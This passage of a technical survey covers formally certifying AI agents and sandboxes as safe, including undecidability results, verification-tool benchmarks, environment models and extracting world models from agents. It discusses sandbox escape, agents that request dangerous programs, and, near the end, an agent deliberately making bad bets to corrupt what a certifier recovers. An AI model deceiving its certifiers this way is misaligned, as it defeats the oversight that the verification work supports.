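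Stating a limit on the controller's size does help, because there are only finitely many controllers with at most $N$ nodes that don't randomise, and an algorithm can check each in turn. For shorter tasks with a time limit, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* puts the search for the best policy with a short description in NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly given instant answers to PP questions. This class lies within PSPACE, so limiting the size of the policy may make the search easier, though nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

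The undecidability theorem requires a question about all policies. Checking one given finite-state controller takes polynomial time, even for the door. An algorithm can compute the chance that a given 122-node controller opens it without waiting for any of the $10^{60}$ copies. This requires the agent's memory to be finite. A program with unlimited memory could simulate a two-counter machine and do harm only if the machine halts, so checking even that one agent would mean solving the halting problem.

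The undecidability theorem requires a probability limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the claim is that no agent can do harm with any probability above zero, the certifier only needs to search the model for a path from the starting state to a bad state, which takes polynomial time. If there is a path, even a blind agent might follow it by luck, and if there isn't, no agent can do harm. At the other extreme, deciding whether some string makes a PFA accept with probability exactly 1 is PSPACE-complete, whereas deciding whether strings can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired is undecidable, as *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* recalls.

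For a sandbox, this favours designs that make escape impossible within the model over designs that only make it unlikely. For example, a sandbox with no network cable is easier to certify than one secured by a long password, although the model could still be wrong about whether a cable is present.

**Observations that never reveal the state.** The door works only if the agent can't see the coin flips. An agent that saw them could adjust the length of the next run of symbols based on the results, and a false record could then pass.

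*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent sometimes learns the state. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. The Tiger problem isn't of this kind, because a growl never proves which door the tiger is behind. In the paper's revised version of the problem, listening occasionally reveals for certain where the tiger is. The chance of such a signal can be arbitrarily small, but the agent's belief still eventually collapses to a single state, so uncertainty can't build up without limit.

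For these POMDPs, an exponential-time algorithm can decide whether some policy meets a specification with probability 1. This holds for a broad family of specifications, including those about what happens infinitely often, for which the same question is undecidable in general POMDPs. In 2025, Asadi and colleagues proved that an exponential-time algorithm can also approximate the highest achievable probability of meeting a specification to within any chosen error. If the specification is to reach a bad state, the result bounds the probability that any agent reaches it.

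The condition can be checked in polynomial time by going through the transitions, but it can't be relaxed very far. Belly and colleagues also define weakly revealing POMDPs, where the agent is sure to work out the state again and again but may need a long series of signals to do so. For some specifications, even the question of whether the agent can satisfy them with probability 1 is undecidable in these POMDPs. The same question is undecidable in strongly revealing environments if an opponent also acts and the agent must ensure that bad states eventually stop occurring.

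In a revealing POMDP, the agent itself must learn the state. An auditor who inspects the system every night but keeps the findings private therefore doesn't make it a revealing POMDP. Sharing the findings with the agent might, but a designer may have good reasons not to share them.

The designer can also add the revealing signals only to the model and leave the real system unchanged. Belly and colleagues call this an optimistic semantics. It is like assuming that the agent sees everything, but the assumption is weaker and the bound can be tighter.

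If the vault with the random four-digit code locks permanently after three steps, whatever the agent does, an all-seeing agent still opens it with certainty. If the state instead leaks with probability 1 in 10,000 before each guess, the imaginary agent succeeds with probability of about 6 in 10,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the vault never locks, that agent can wait for a leak, and the bound returns to 1. Assuming occasional leaks instead of full visibility therefore helps with secrets that matter only briefly, but it turns a polynomial computation into an exponential one.

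### Which certificates the theorem blocks

The theorem blocks a kind of claim by ruling out any procedure that decides every such claim correctly. Many individual claims of that kind can still be proved, for example by using the bound for an agent that observes the full state.

However, any set of proof rules that never proves anything false must fail to certify some safe environments. Suppose such a set could prove every true claim of the form "no agent in this POMDP exceeds the limit". An algorithm could then decide whether any given POMDP is safe by alternately checking possible proofs and possible plans for the agent until it found either a proof or a harmful plan. The undecidability theorem shows that no algorithm can do this. The examples in the undecidability proofs are artificial, such as a lock built around a program that runs forever, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often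 the rules would miss an ordinary safe sandbox.

In the table, $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and "no" means only that an algorithm exists, however long it may take.

| Claim about a given POMDP | Blocked in general? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This finite-state controller does harm with probability below $\lambda$ | No | The certifier solves linear equations |
| No agent ever does harm with probability above $\lambda$ | Yes | The search for a harmful plan may never end |
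| No agent with finite memory does so | Yes | Harmful plans can already use finite memory |
| No deterministic controller with at most $N$ nodes does so | No | There are finitely many to check |
| No agent does so within $H$ steps | No | There are finitely many histories |
| No agent can do harm at all | No | The certifier looks for a path to a bad state |
| No agent does harm with probability above $\lambda$, give or take a chosen error, and the POMDP is strongly revealing | No | The agent's uncertainty keeps collapsing |
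| No policy keeps the probability of harm below $\lambda$ | Yes | The search for a safe policy may never end |

A developer who wants to release one trained agent will usually make the claim in the first row. The theorem matters more to a regulator who invites companies to submit sandboxes and promises to rule on whether each is safe forever against every possible agent. If the limit is not zero, that regulator needs either a third verdict, "undetermined", or a rule that the applicant must supply the proof. A company could then submit a safe sandbox and still not get a certificate, but it could reapply with a time limit or a design whose safety is easier to prove.

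## Estimating the computation when the problem is decidable but large

Checking one trained agent against a given model takes time polynomial in the number of pairs of world state and memory node.

### State explosion

Each yes-or-no variable in a compressed model doubles the number of states, so $k$ variables give $2^k$ states. With 40 variables there are about a trillion states, and storing one eight-byte probability for each takes nearly nine terabytes. With 300 variables there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Increasing the number of robots on the 12-cell grid from one to ten raises the number of states from 12 to $12^{10}$, about 62 billion. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

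Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a model that includes them has infinitely many states. A certifier can divide the range of each quantity into cells and treat each combination of cells as one state. With 100 cells per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to make this rigorous. The certifier computes a bound on the error that the cells introduce, tightens the specification by that amount and runs a model checker on the finite model. If the result is inconclusive, the certifier repeats the process with finer cells. According to Abate, current algorithms either take a long time to build a small finite model or quickly build one that takes a lot of computation to analyse.

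### The agent's memory

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its next token depends only on the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that such a model is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. If the vocabulary has $T$ tokens and the window holds $K$ of them, there are about $T^K$ contexts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 200,000 tokens, that is

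$$(10^5)^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

This number would take several hundred pages to write out. If we treat the model as a finite-state controller, it has this many nodes, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the controller is impractical. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with a much shorter context window, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about $10^{9632}$. GPT-3's training data contained about $5\times10^{11}$ tokens.

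Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that grammar and meaning allow only a small number $b$ of plausible next words, which reduces the count to about $T\,b^{K-1}$. But even with $b=2$, the larger model above would have about $10^{60{,}000}$ plausible contexts. Unless something keeps gibberish out of the context window, a sound verifier must check those contexts too, because an attacker might send them.

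A small environment may produce only a few of these contexts. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the simplest case, in which the language model receives only the current state and keeps no record of earlier ones, so its memory adds no nodes. The verifier builds the Markov chain step by step and prompts the language model for an action in each state it reaches. Most of the running time is spent waiting for answers, since each one requires a prompt, a generated text and a program to extract the action from it. At two seconds per answer, a million reachable states would take 23 days. A typical policy from reinforcement learning needs only one fast pass through a network for each state. In the paper's tests, such policies also met the safety requirements more often.

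A verifier could follow an agent step by step, storing only one context at a time. A context of 200,000 tokens fits into about 425 kilobytes, so this would take little memory, though perhaps an astronomically long time. Problems in PSPACE can likewise be solved with limited memory but may take very long. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, state that if the context, the stored values and the running time all have limits, deciding whether a tool-using agent is safe is PSPACE-complete, even for someone who has a full description of the agent. Therefore, as far as anyone knows, having a language model's weights doesn't give the verifier a fast general method.

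### Agents that can write to files

Many agents can also save notes to files and read them back later, so their memory extends beyond the context window. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this adds to a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, when its numbers have finite precision. On its own, a fixed transformer of this kind can't do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, because rounding eventually makes the signals that mark each token's position repeat and turns very small weights into zeros. But if the transformer runs in a loop with a memory and simple tools, the resulting agent can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

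Checking whether such an agent is safe can require solving the halting problem. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that has its computer run a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, requests a dangerous one. The agent is therefore unsafe on exactly those inputs for which the first program halts. If that program is an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as input, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent is safe. Anyone can confirm that an input is unsafe by running the agent until it requests the dangerous program. But no procedure can list all the safe inputs, because on those the agent waits forever.

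Franco and Gershenson also prove that every predictor that always gives an answer is wrong about some agent, namely one that runs the predictor on its own description and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security in language-model agents, likewise equates predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action with the halting problem. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that verification is undecidable for agents whose memory is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state at each step. This holds even for a single agent that observes everything, but the proof treats the network's inputs and outputs as exact real numbers, which physical computers have to round.

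Real disks are finite too, so strictly speaking the problem is decidable for any physical agent. But a one-terabyte disk can hold about $10^{2.4\text{ trillion}}$ different contents, and no verifier could check them all. A time limit helps more than a finite disk does. If the operator stops every program after a minute and every run after 100 requests, a verifier can settle any one input by running the agent in an isolated copy of its environment, without waiting for a program that may never finish. The number of possible inputs is still enormous.

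### What current tools can handle

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the model checker Storm, which is about ten years old, even when the user can give only an interval for each transition probability. Chakraborty and colleagues compared Storm and PAYNT with their own synthesis method, CPLUS, on POMDPs with 9 to 400 states, with a limit of ten minutes for each tool.

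| Problem | States | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, moves always succeed | 15 | 6 s | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Maze, moves succeed 80% of the time | 15 | 8 s | 0.01 s | 232 s |
| Hallway | 24 | 69 s | None found | 0.01 s |
| 5 × 5 grids | 25 | 5 s | 0.004 s | None found |
| Find the duplicate in a five-card deck | 356 | None found | None found | 93 s |
| 20 × 20 grids | 400 | None found | 0.01 s (4 of 5 grids) | None found |

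The number of states doesn't predict these times well. Both mazes have 15 states, but Storm explored 22 beliefs in the first and about 17 million in the second, because unreliable moves in the second create many more possible beliefs about the agent's position. PAYNT solved both almost immediately because it searches small controllers, and ones with one or two nodes were enough. On the 5 × 5 grids, Storm explored nearly 18 million beliefs and still couldn't guarantee a nonzero probability of staying safe, because it had no safe plan for the beliefs at which it stopped exploring.

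These are times for finding a controller, which is harder than checking one. In the four-card version of the card game, CPLUS ended with a 356-node controller for a 197-state model, so its last check covered up to 70,132 node-state pairs. The whole run, with nine rounds of queries and checks, took under four minutes.

If the policy is a neural network, the verifier has to analyze the network's calculations. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has two cases, so 300 units can give up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Leading verifiers avoid checking every combination by taking a whole range of inputs, such as every speed between two limits, and calculating bounds on each layer's output. If the final bound is too loose to prove the claim, they split the problem into smaller cases and calculate the bounds again.

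Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One long-standing set of problems uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 units. Another set uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and concerns controllers for physical systems with two to six state variables. This second set is the closest to certifying an agent, because the safety property has to hold over the whole range of states and the network includes a model of how the system moves.

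The vision transformers in VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them cut them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Some of the verification problems for this classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

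The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because the participants vote on which problems to include and the time limits for each set normally add up to at most six hours. In a separate test, the same tool had up to 1,000 seconds per question to decide whether a slight change to an image could change a classifier's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, or about 5%. For one of the six classifiers, it ran out of time on 14%.

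How a developer trains a network also affects how hard it is to verify. In that test, only about 1.3% of checks timed out for the two classifiers trained to withstand the largest changes. But these classifiers labeled about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the two trained on the same images to withstand smaller changes.

### Certificates that avoid listing the states

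In theory, even simple networks can be hard to verify. One set of competition problems encodes logical formulas as networks with a single hidden layer, where a certain output is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Verifying these networks is therefore NP-hard. The tools still solve most of the competition's problems, because NP-hardness doesn't make every case difficult and engineered systems often have structure that a verifier can use.

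Forty on/off lamps in a building multiply the number of states by about a trillion, but the certifier can leave them out if they don't affect where the robot goes or what counts as harm. More generally, an abstraction merges states whose differences don't matter to the specification. If the merged model over-approximates the original, a proof that the merged model is safe also holds for the original.

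A certifier can also avoid building a finite model altogether by finding a function that proves the system safe. For systems that involve chance, one such function is a supermartingale. It gives every state a number $V(s)$ that is never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state. From any other state, its expected value after one step must not be higher than its current value:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,V(s') \le V(s).$$

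The probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s_0$ is then at most $V(s_0)$. If it were higher, the average value of $V$ would eventually rise above its starting value, which the inequality rules out.

Suppose a robot is $n$ steps from a cliff. At each move, it steps away from the edge with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. It may wander any distance away, so the model has infinitely many states. Let $V(n)=2^{-n}$, which equals 1 at the edge. Its expected value after one move is

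$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,2^{-(n+1)}+\tfrac{1}{3}\,2^{-(n-1)} = 2^{-n}.$$

So a robot that starts ten steps away falls with probability at most $2^{-10}$, just under 1 in 1,000, however long it runs. One line of algebra covers every state, but someone first had to come up with the function $2^{-n}$.

Barrier certificates use a similar idea to show that a system never crosses from its starting region into an unsafe one. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) applies them to an agent's beliefs. The method requires a function that is negative for the starting belief, positive for every unsafe belief (one that assigns too much probability to the bad states), and never increasing, whatever the agent does or observes. If such a function exists, no agent can reach an unsafe belief at the chosen time. The conditions can also allow for transition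 probabilities known only to within an interval. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses a related method, which encloses all the beliefs an agent can reach in a region that is easier to describe.

The methods in both papers search for polynomials and prove that they satisfy the conditions by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. For instance, $x^2-2x+2$ is never negative because it equals $(x-1)^2+1^2$. You can check this by multiplying out, but finding the squares for a long polynomial takes a computer search. The 2018 paper uses a small example in which a Mars rover looks for valuable rocks on a four-by-four grid.

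Abate calls finding the certificate the practical crux of this approach and describes a loop for doing it. A learner trains a neural network to satisfy the conditions on a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole state space for a state where the network violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and retrains the network. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate. The solver needs the full model, and a certifier with only samples gets a statistical guarantee instead.

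A neural certificate can be hard to check, because checking it is a neural-network verification problem. The control problems in the 2026 competition are of this kind, which is one reason their networks are so small.

For a fixed finite-state controller and a finite model, a certificate always exists if the agent is safe, because the exact probability of harm from each pair of state and controller node satisfies all the conditions for a supermartingale. But that function may have no short formula, in which case writing it down takes as much space as listing the states, which the certifier wanted to avoid doing.

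### What AI provers change

AI systems that find proofs make the search for certificates cheaper. In the loop that Abate describes, the guesses can come from any source, because a sound check rejects bad guesses and they only waste time. So a certifier can use a powerful AI prover without trusting it. If the prover finds functions or abstractions that people and older tools miss, the certifier can handle larger systems for the same money.

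AI also makes verifiers easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 97% of the winner's score. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh.

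The competition doesn't yet require a tool to supply a proof when it declares a network safe. Bugs are common enough for this to matter. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want to require proofs eventually. A certifier would then have to trust only the program that checks the proofs, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

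An AI prover can't make an undecidable problem decidable, however capable it becomes, because it is an algorithm and the undecidability theorems apply to all algorithms.

They also can't shorten a proof that has to be long. If every safe agent in a PSPACE-complete problem had a certificate of polynomial length that was quick to check, the problem would be in NP and NP would equal PSPACE, which most theorists doubt. So there are probably safe agents whose shortest certificates are too long for anyone to write down. Nobody knows whether this is true of the agents that companies build from large language models. The results for image classifiers suggest that it may depend partly on whether the developer trains the agent to be easy to verify.

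## Obtaining an environment model and knowing how far to trust it

A certifier needs an environment model and a reason to trust it. If the model leaves out a staircase, a robot can fall down the stairs even when the proof based on that model has no errors. Engineers can write the model by hand, derive it from physics or learn it from data. They can also have a language model write it as a program, or try to extract it from the agent.

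### Six levels of model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it.

| Level | Environment model | What the certifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | That the world resembles the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator's predictions |
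| 2 | A learned distribution over cause-and-effect models | The learning method, which people can test against accepted scientific models |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | The experts |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | Physics, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the claim holds in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

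Levels 0 and 5 use no environment model. A Level 0 safety claim depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while a Level 5 claim doesn't depend on the environment. One Level 5 claim might be that a program stops after sending ten messages, whatever replies it gets. Claims like this rarely show whether anyone will be harmed.

A certificate can mix levels, for instance by using a strong model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. The ranking compares kinds of model, so a particular Level 3 model may still contain an error that its auditors missed.

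### Writing, deriving and learning models

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at Level 4 or 5, and expect engineers to understand a model's assumptions better when they write it by hand than when they obtain it any other way.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), give a small example, in which a car drives in a straight line towards an obstacle. The model consists of equations for its position and speed, plus a disturbance that can change its acceleration by any amount up to a limit $d_{\max}$. If the car is moving at speed $v$ and its brakes can slow it at a rate $B$, it can stop in time as long as its distance from the obstacle is more than

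$$\frac{v^2}{2(B-d_{\max})}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with $B=8$ and $d_{\max}=1$ (both in metres per second squared), that is about 28.6 metres, compared with 25 without the disturbance. A controller that always keeps this margin never hits the obstacle, and the proof covers every pattern of disturbance within the limit. Fulton and Platzer then let a learning agent choose freely among the actions that the proof allows. The agent stays safe however it learns, as long as the equations are accurate. On ice, braking might slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared, and with the same disturbance limit it would need 200 metres to stop.

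The car can compare its motion with the model's equations as it drives and raise an alarm when they disagree, but by then the guarantee no longer holds. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm then lets the agent try any action, and a refined version rewards it for returning to conditions that fit the model.

Hand-written models can also leave out things the modeler didn't think of. The software that runs a printer exchanges signals with it through a fixed interface, so an engineer can list everything that might happen. But a self-driving car meets an unknown number of road users and perceives them through imperfect cameras, so its designers may not know all the variables that matter, let alone how they change.

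One could reach Level 4 by starting from the laws of physics and proving that a simpler model is faithful to them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that known physics is accurate enough for this, as long as the specification also keeps the system out of conditions where the theories might fail. This approach requires an immense amount of computation, which engineers could reduce by building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Physics also doesn't supply the starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to get from observation.

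Learning a model from data takes less knowledge, but learned models often make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this problem by keeping a distribution over theories. Where the data are sparse, the theories disagree, which shows that the prediction is unreliable. The exact calculation is usually intractable, but neural network approximations can improve with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues place these approximations at Level 2.

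According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" now covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Many of these systems are in a form that no model checker can read, so a developer's claim that an agent has a world model does not mean that the model can be checked.

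A language model can write the environment model as a program with explicit states and probabilities. This takes much less labour than writing it by hand, and experts can read the result. Dalrymple and colleagues put such programs at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty. A readable program makes it easier for experts to spot an omission, such as a missing staircase, but only if they know the staircase exists.

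### People and other unpredictable parties

Nobody can give a reliable probability for what a person will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to understand, since it would amount to a general AI. They suggest instead listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the agent to be safe for every one of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The verifier considers the worst behaviour in the set, rather than averaging over all of them as it would if they were assigned equal probabilities.

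Once the agent is a fixed controller, only the people have choices left, so the combined system is an MDP in which they choose the actions. The certifier can bound the probability of harm as it does for the claim about every agent. The risk of false alarms is also the same, because the calculation treats the people as if they could see the whole state, including the agent's memory.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 doorways, and whenever somebody steps out, it fails to stop in time with probability 1 in 100. If a person steps out of each doorway with a known probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a collision is about 0.001. If the model allows people to behave in any way, the worst case is that somebody steps out every time, and the probability is about 0.63. If the model allows at most two people to step out, the worst-case probability is about 0.02.

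The certifier has to decide how much behaviour the environment model should allow. In a model of traffic where other drivers may do anything physically possible, one of them can always cause a crash, so every driving policy fails. Ruling out the wildest manoeuvres makes the check useful, but then the certificate holds only if nobody attempts them. The choice is even harder for an agent that gives advice. If the model allows users to hurt themselves whatever the agent tells them, even an agent that never answers will fail, unless the specification counts only the harm that the agent causes.

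### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

Engineers often know the probabilities for motors and sensors roughly. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. Suilen and colleagues describe it as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary called nature chooses probabilities from the set. A guarantee that holds against nature's worst choice holds for every model in the set. In an interval MDP, the most common type of robust MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound.

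The robot on the grid had to complete three moves with probability above 0.7. If each move succeeds with a probability between 0.88 and 0.92, the worst case is $0.88^3$, about 0.68, which is too low to certify the robot. If the interval is 0.89 to 0.91, the worst case is about 0.705, which is high enough. The engineers therefore have to show that each move succeeds with a probability of at least 0.888.

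Finding nature's worst choice for one action requires little computation beyond sorting the outcomes from worst to best. Suppose an action leads to harm with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, to a delay with probability between 0.05 and 0.30, and to a safe state with probability between 0.70 and 0.90. Start with the lower bounds, which add up to 0.76 and leave 0.24 to distribute. Harm is the worst outcome, so it gets another 0.04, the most its interval allows. The remaining 0.20 goes to the delay, the next worst outcome. The worst case is 0.05 for harm, 0.25 for a delay and 0.70 for safety. The algorithm repeats this for every state and action until the values converge. Besides Storm, the model checker PRISM supports interval MDPs.

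This method treats each interval separately, which can be too pessimistic. For example, suppose a drone crashes only if a gust pushes it left on its first crossing of a valley and right on its second. The probability $p$ of a push to the left is unknown, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, but it is the same both times. The chance of a crash is then $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. If $p$ could differ between crossings, the worst case would be 0.9 and then 0.1, and the bound would rise to 0.81. Modelling such links makes the bound tighter but the computation harder. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy for discounted rewards takes polynomial time for separate intervals and is NP-hard when uncertain probabilities in different states can depend on one another.

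In an interval MDP, the best guaranteed reward is the same whether or not nature must stick to its earlier choices of transition probabilities, but in a POMDP it can differ. A certifier who isn't sure which case applies can assume that nature chooses afresh each time, which is more cautious. Finding the best policy for a robust POMDP is at least as hard as for an ordinary one, so it is undecidable over unlimited time. Checking a fixed controller remains tractable, because its product with the POMDP is a Markov chain with interval transition probabilities.

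Sometimes a certifier knows how likely each model is. For a drone, weather records give a distribution over wind conditions, and the certifier may want to know how likely the drone is to fly safely on a random day. That probability depends on whether the operator can check the weather first and choose a policy to suit it, or must use one policy for all conditions.

Engineers usually get the intervals from repeated trials, but the intervals cover only the transitions someone has listed. The standard algorithms require each transition either to be impossible or to have a probability with a lower bound above zero, so in an interval MDP with no transition from the corridor to the staircase, that fall has probability zero.

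### How model error accumulates

To allow for a model that is simply wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple bound. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It then stays right for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If an agent provably meets a specification over $n$ steps in the model, it meets the specification in the real world with at least this probability. The bound for 10,000 steps is about 0.37 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and 0.99 when it is 1 in a million. Keeping the total risk from model error below 1 in 1,000 over the same number of steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 in 10 million. An agent takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes if it acts ten times a second, or in about a week if it acts once a minute.

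The condition "if the model has been right so far" matters. Without it, the certifier knows only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may then fall in different runs, so the safe bound is $1-n\varepsilon$, which is zero for 10,000 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000.

The same reasoning works for a specification with a probability threshold. If moves on the grid really succeed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the model is wrong about one move in ten. It is right about all three moves with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, so the error can lower the chance of success by at most 0.271, from 0.729 to 0.458. The actual chance, as before, is 0.512.

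The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification. A model that gets the colour of a wall wrong may still predict collisions correctly, and the certifier needs to count only the errors that could affect the specification. A looser model is also wrong less often. The model of the car is wrong about the disturbance only when the disturbance exceeds the model's limit, so raising that limit lowers $\varepsilon$ but makes the car keep a greater distance.

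The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what the agent does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain none of the forklifts that use it. An error rate measured in the corridor doesn't measure the model's error on the shortcut, and an agent that plans with the model will tend to prefer routes that look better than they are. The certifier therefore needs a bound on $\varepsilon$ in the places this particular policy goes. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish such a bound for an open environment.

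### Extracting a model from the agent

An agent that can reach many different goals presumably knows a lot about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a certifier can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem applies to a finite MDP in which the agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent accepts goals made up of sub-goals, such as "reach the charger, then press the button", and can also accept a choice between two such goals. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

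The certifier recovers each probability by offering the agent bets. Suppose the certifier wants to know how often a move succeeds. For different values of $k$, it asks the agent to make 100 attempts and to bet, with its first action, on either "at most $k$ successes" or "more than $k$ successes". If the true probability is 0.9, a perfect agent bets on "more" up to $k=89$ and on "at most" from $k=90$. The switch at 90 gives the probability. The certifier needs only the first action, so nobody has to carry out the attempts.

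For an agent that doesn't randomise, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.9$, $\delta=0.1$ and 101 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.045. It shrinks as the agent achieves longer goals or fails less often. Richens and colleagues see recovering a model from the agent as a way around the shortage of models, because the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is also when safety matters more.

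An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed some goals completely, so it didn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and fell at about the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The method is much weaker for rare hazards. If an action causes an accident with probability 1 in 10,000, then with the same $\delta$ and the same 101 sub-goals, the error can be up to 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability of the accident. Reducing the error to the size of the probability itself requires goals with more than 22,000 sub-goals. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ may fall 10% short of the best possible performance, and ignoring a hazard of 1 in 10,000 barely lowers its performance on a short task. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is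 imperfect or handles only goals of limited length may never have had to learn some rare transitions. A specification with a limit of 1 in 1,000 may depend on those transitions.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that concern only the next state while its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

The certifier also has to list the states before posing any goals. The method estimates the probabilities of moving between these states, but it can't add the staircase if the list omits it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals, so the recovered probabilities can be wrong if the agent deliberately makes bad bets.

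The theorem covers new goals in an unchanging environment. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proved that an agent that copes with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect. According to Richens and colleagues, coping with such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

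Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise and to POMDPs. The condition is that $\delta$ is below 1/2, because an agent that flips a coin between two bets already does half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing. With $m$ attempts per bet, which takes goals with $2m+1$ sub-goals, the error is at most

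$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac{1}{m}, \qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P=0.9$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 attempts, this is about 0.054. For the accident with probability 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.017, roughly 170 times the accident's probability.

The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the bets have no deadline. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the attempts, without ever knowing where it is. It needs knowledge only to choose the better bet. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long.

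The goals must also refer to the true states, because the recovery can fail if they refer only to what the agent observes. For example, when all states look the same, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. This limits the theorem's use for real agents, since developers often train and test them on what appears on a screen or in a log.

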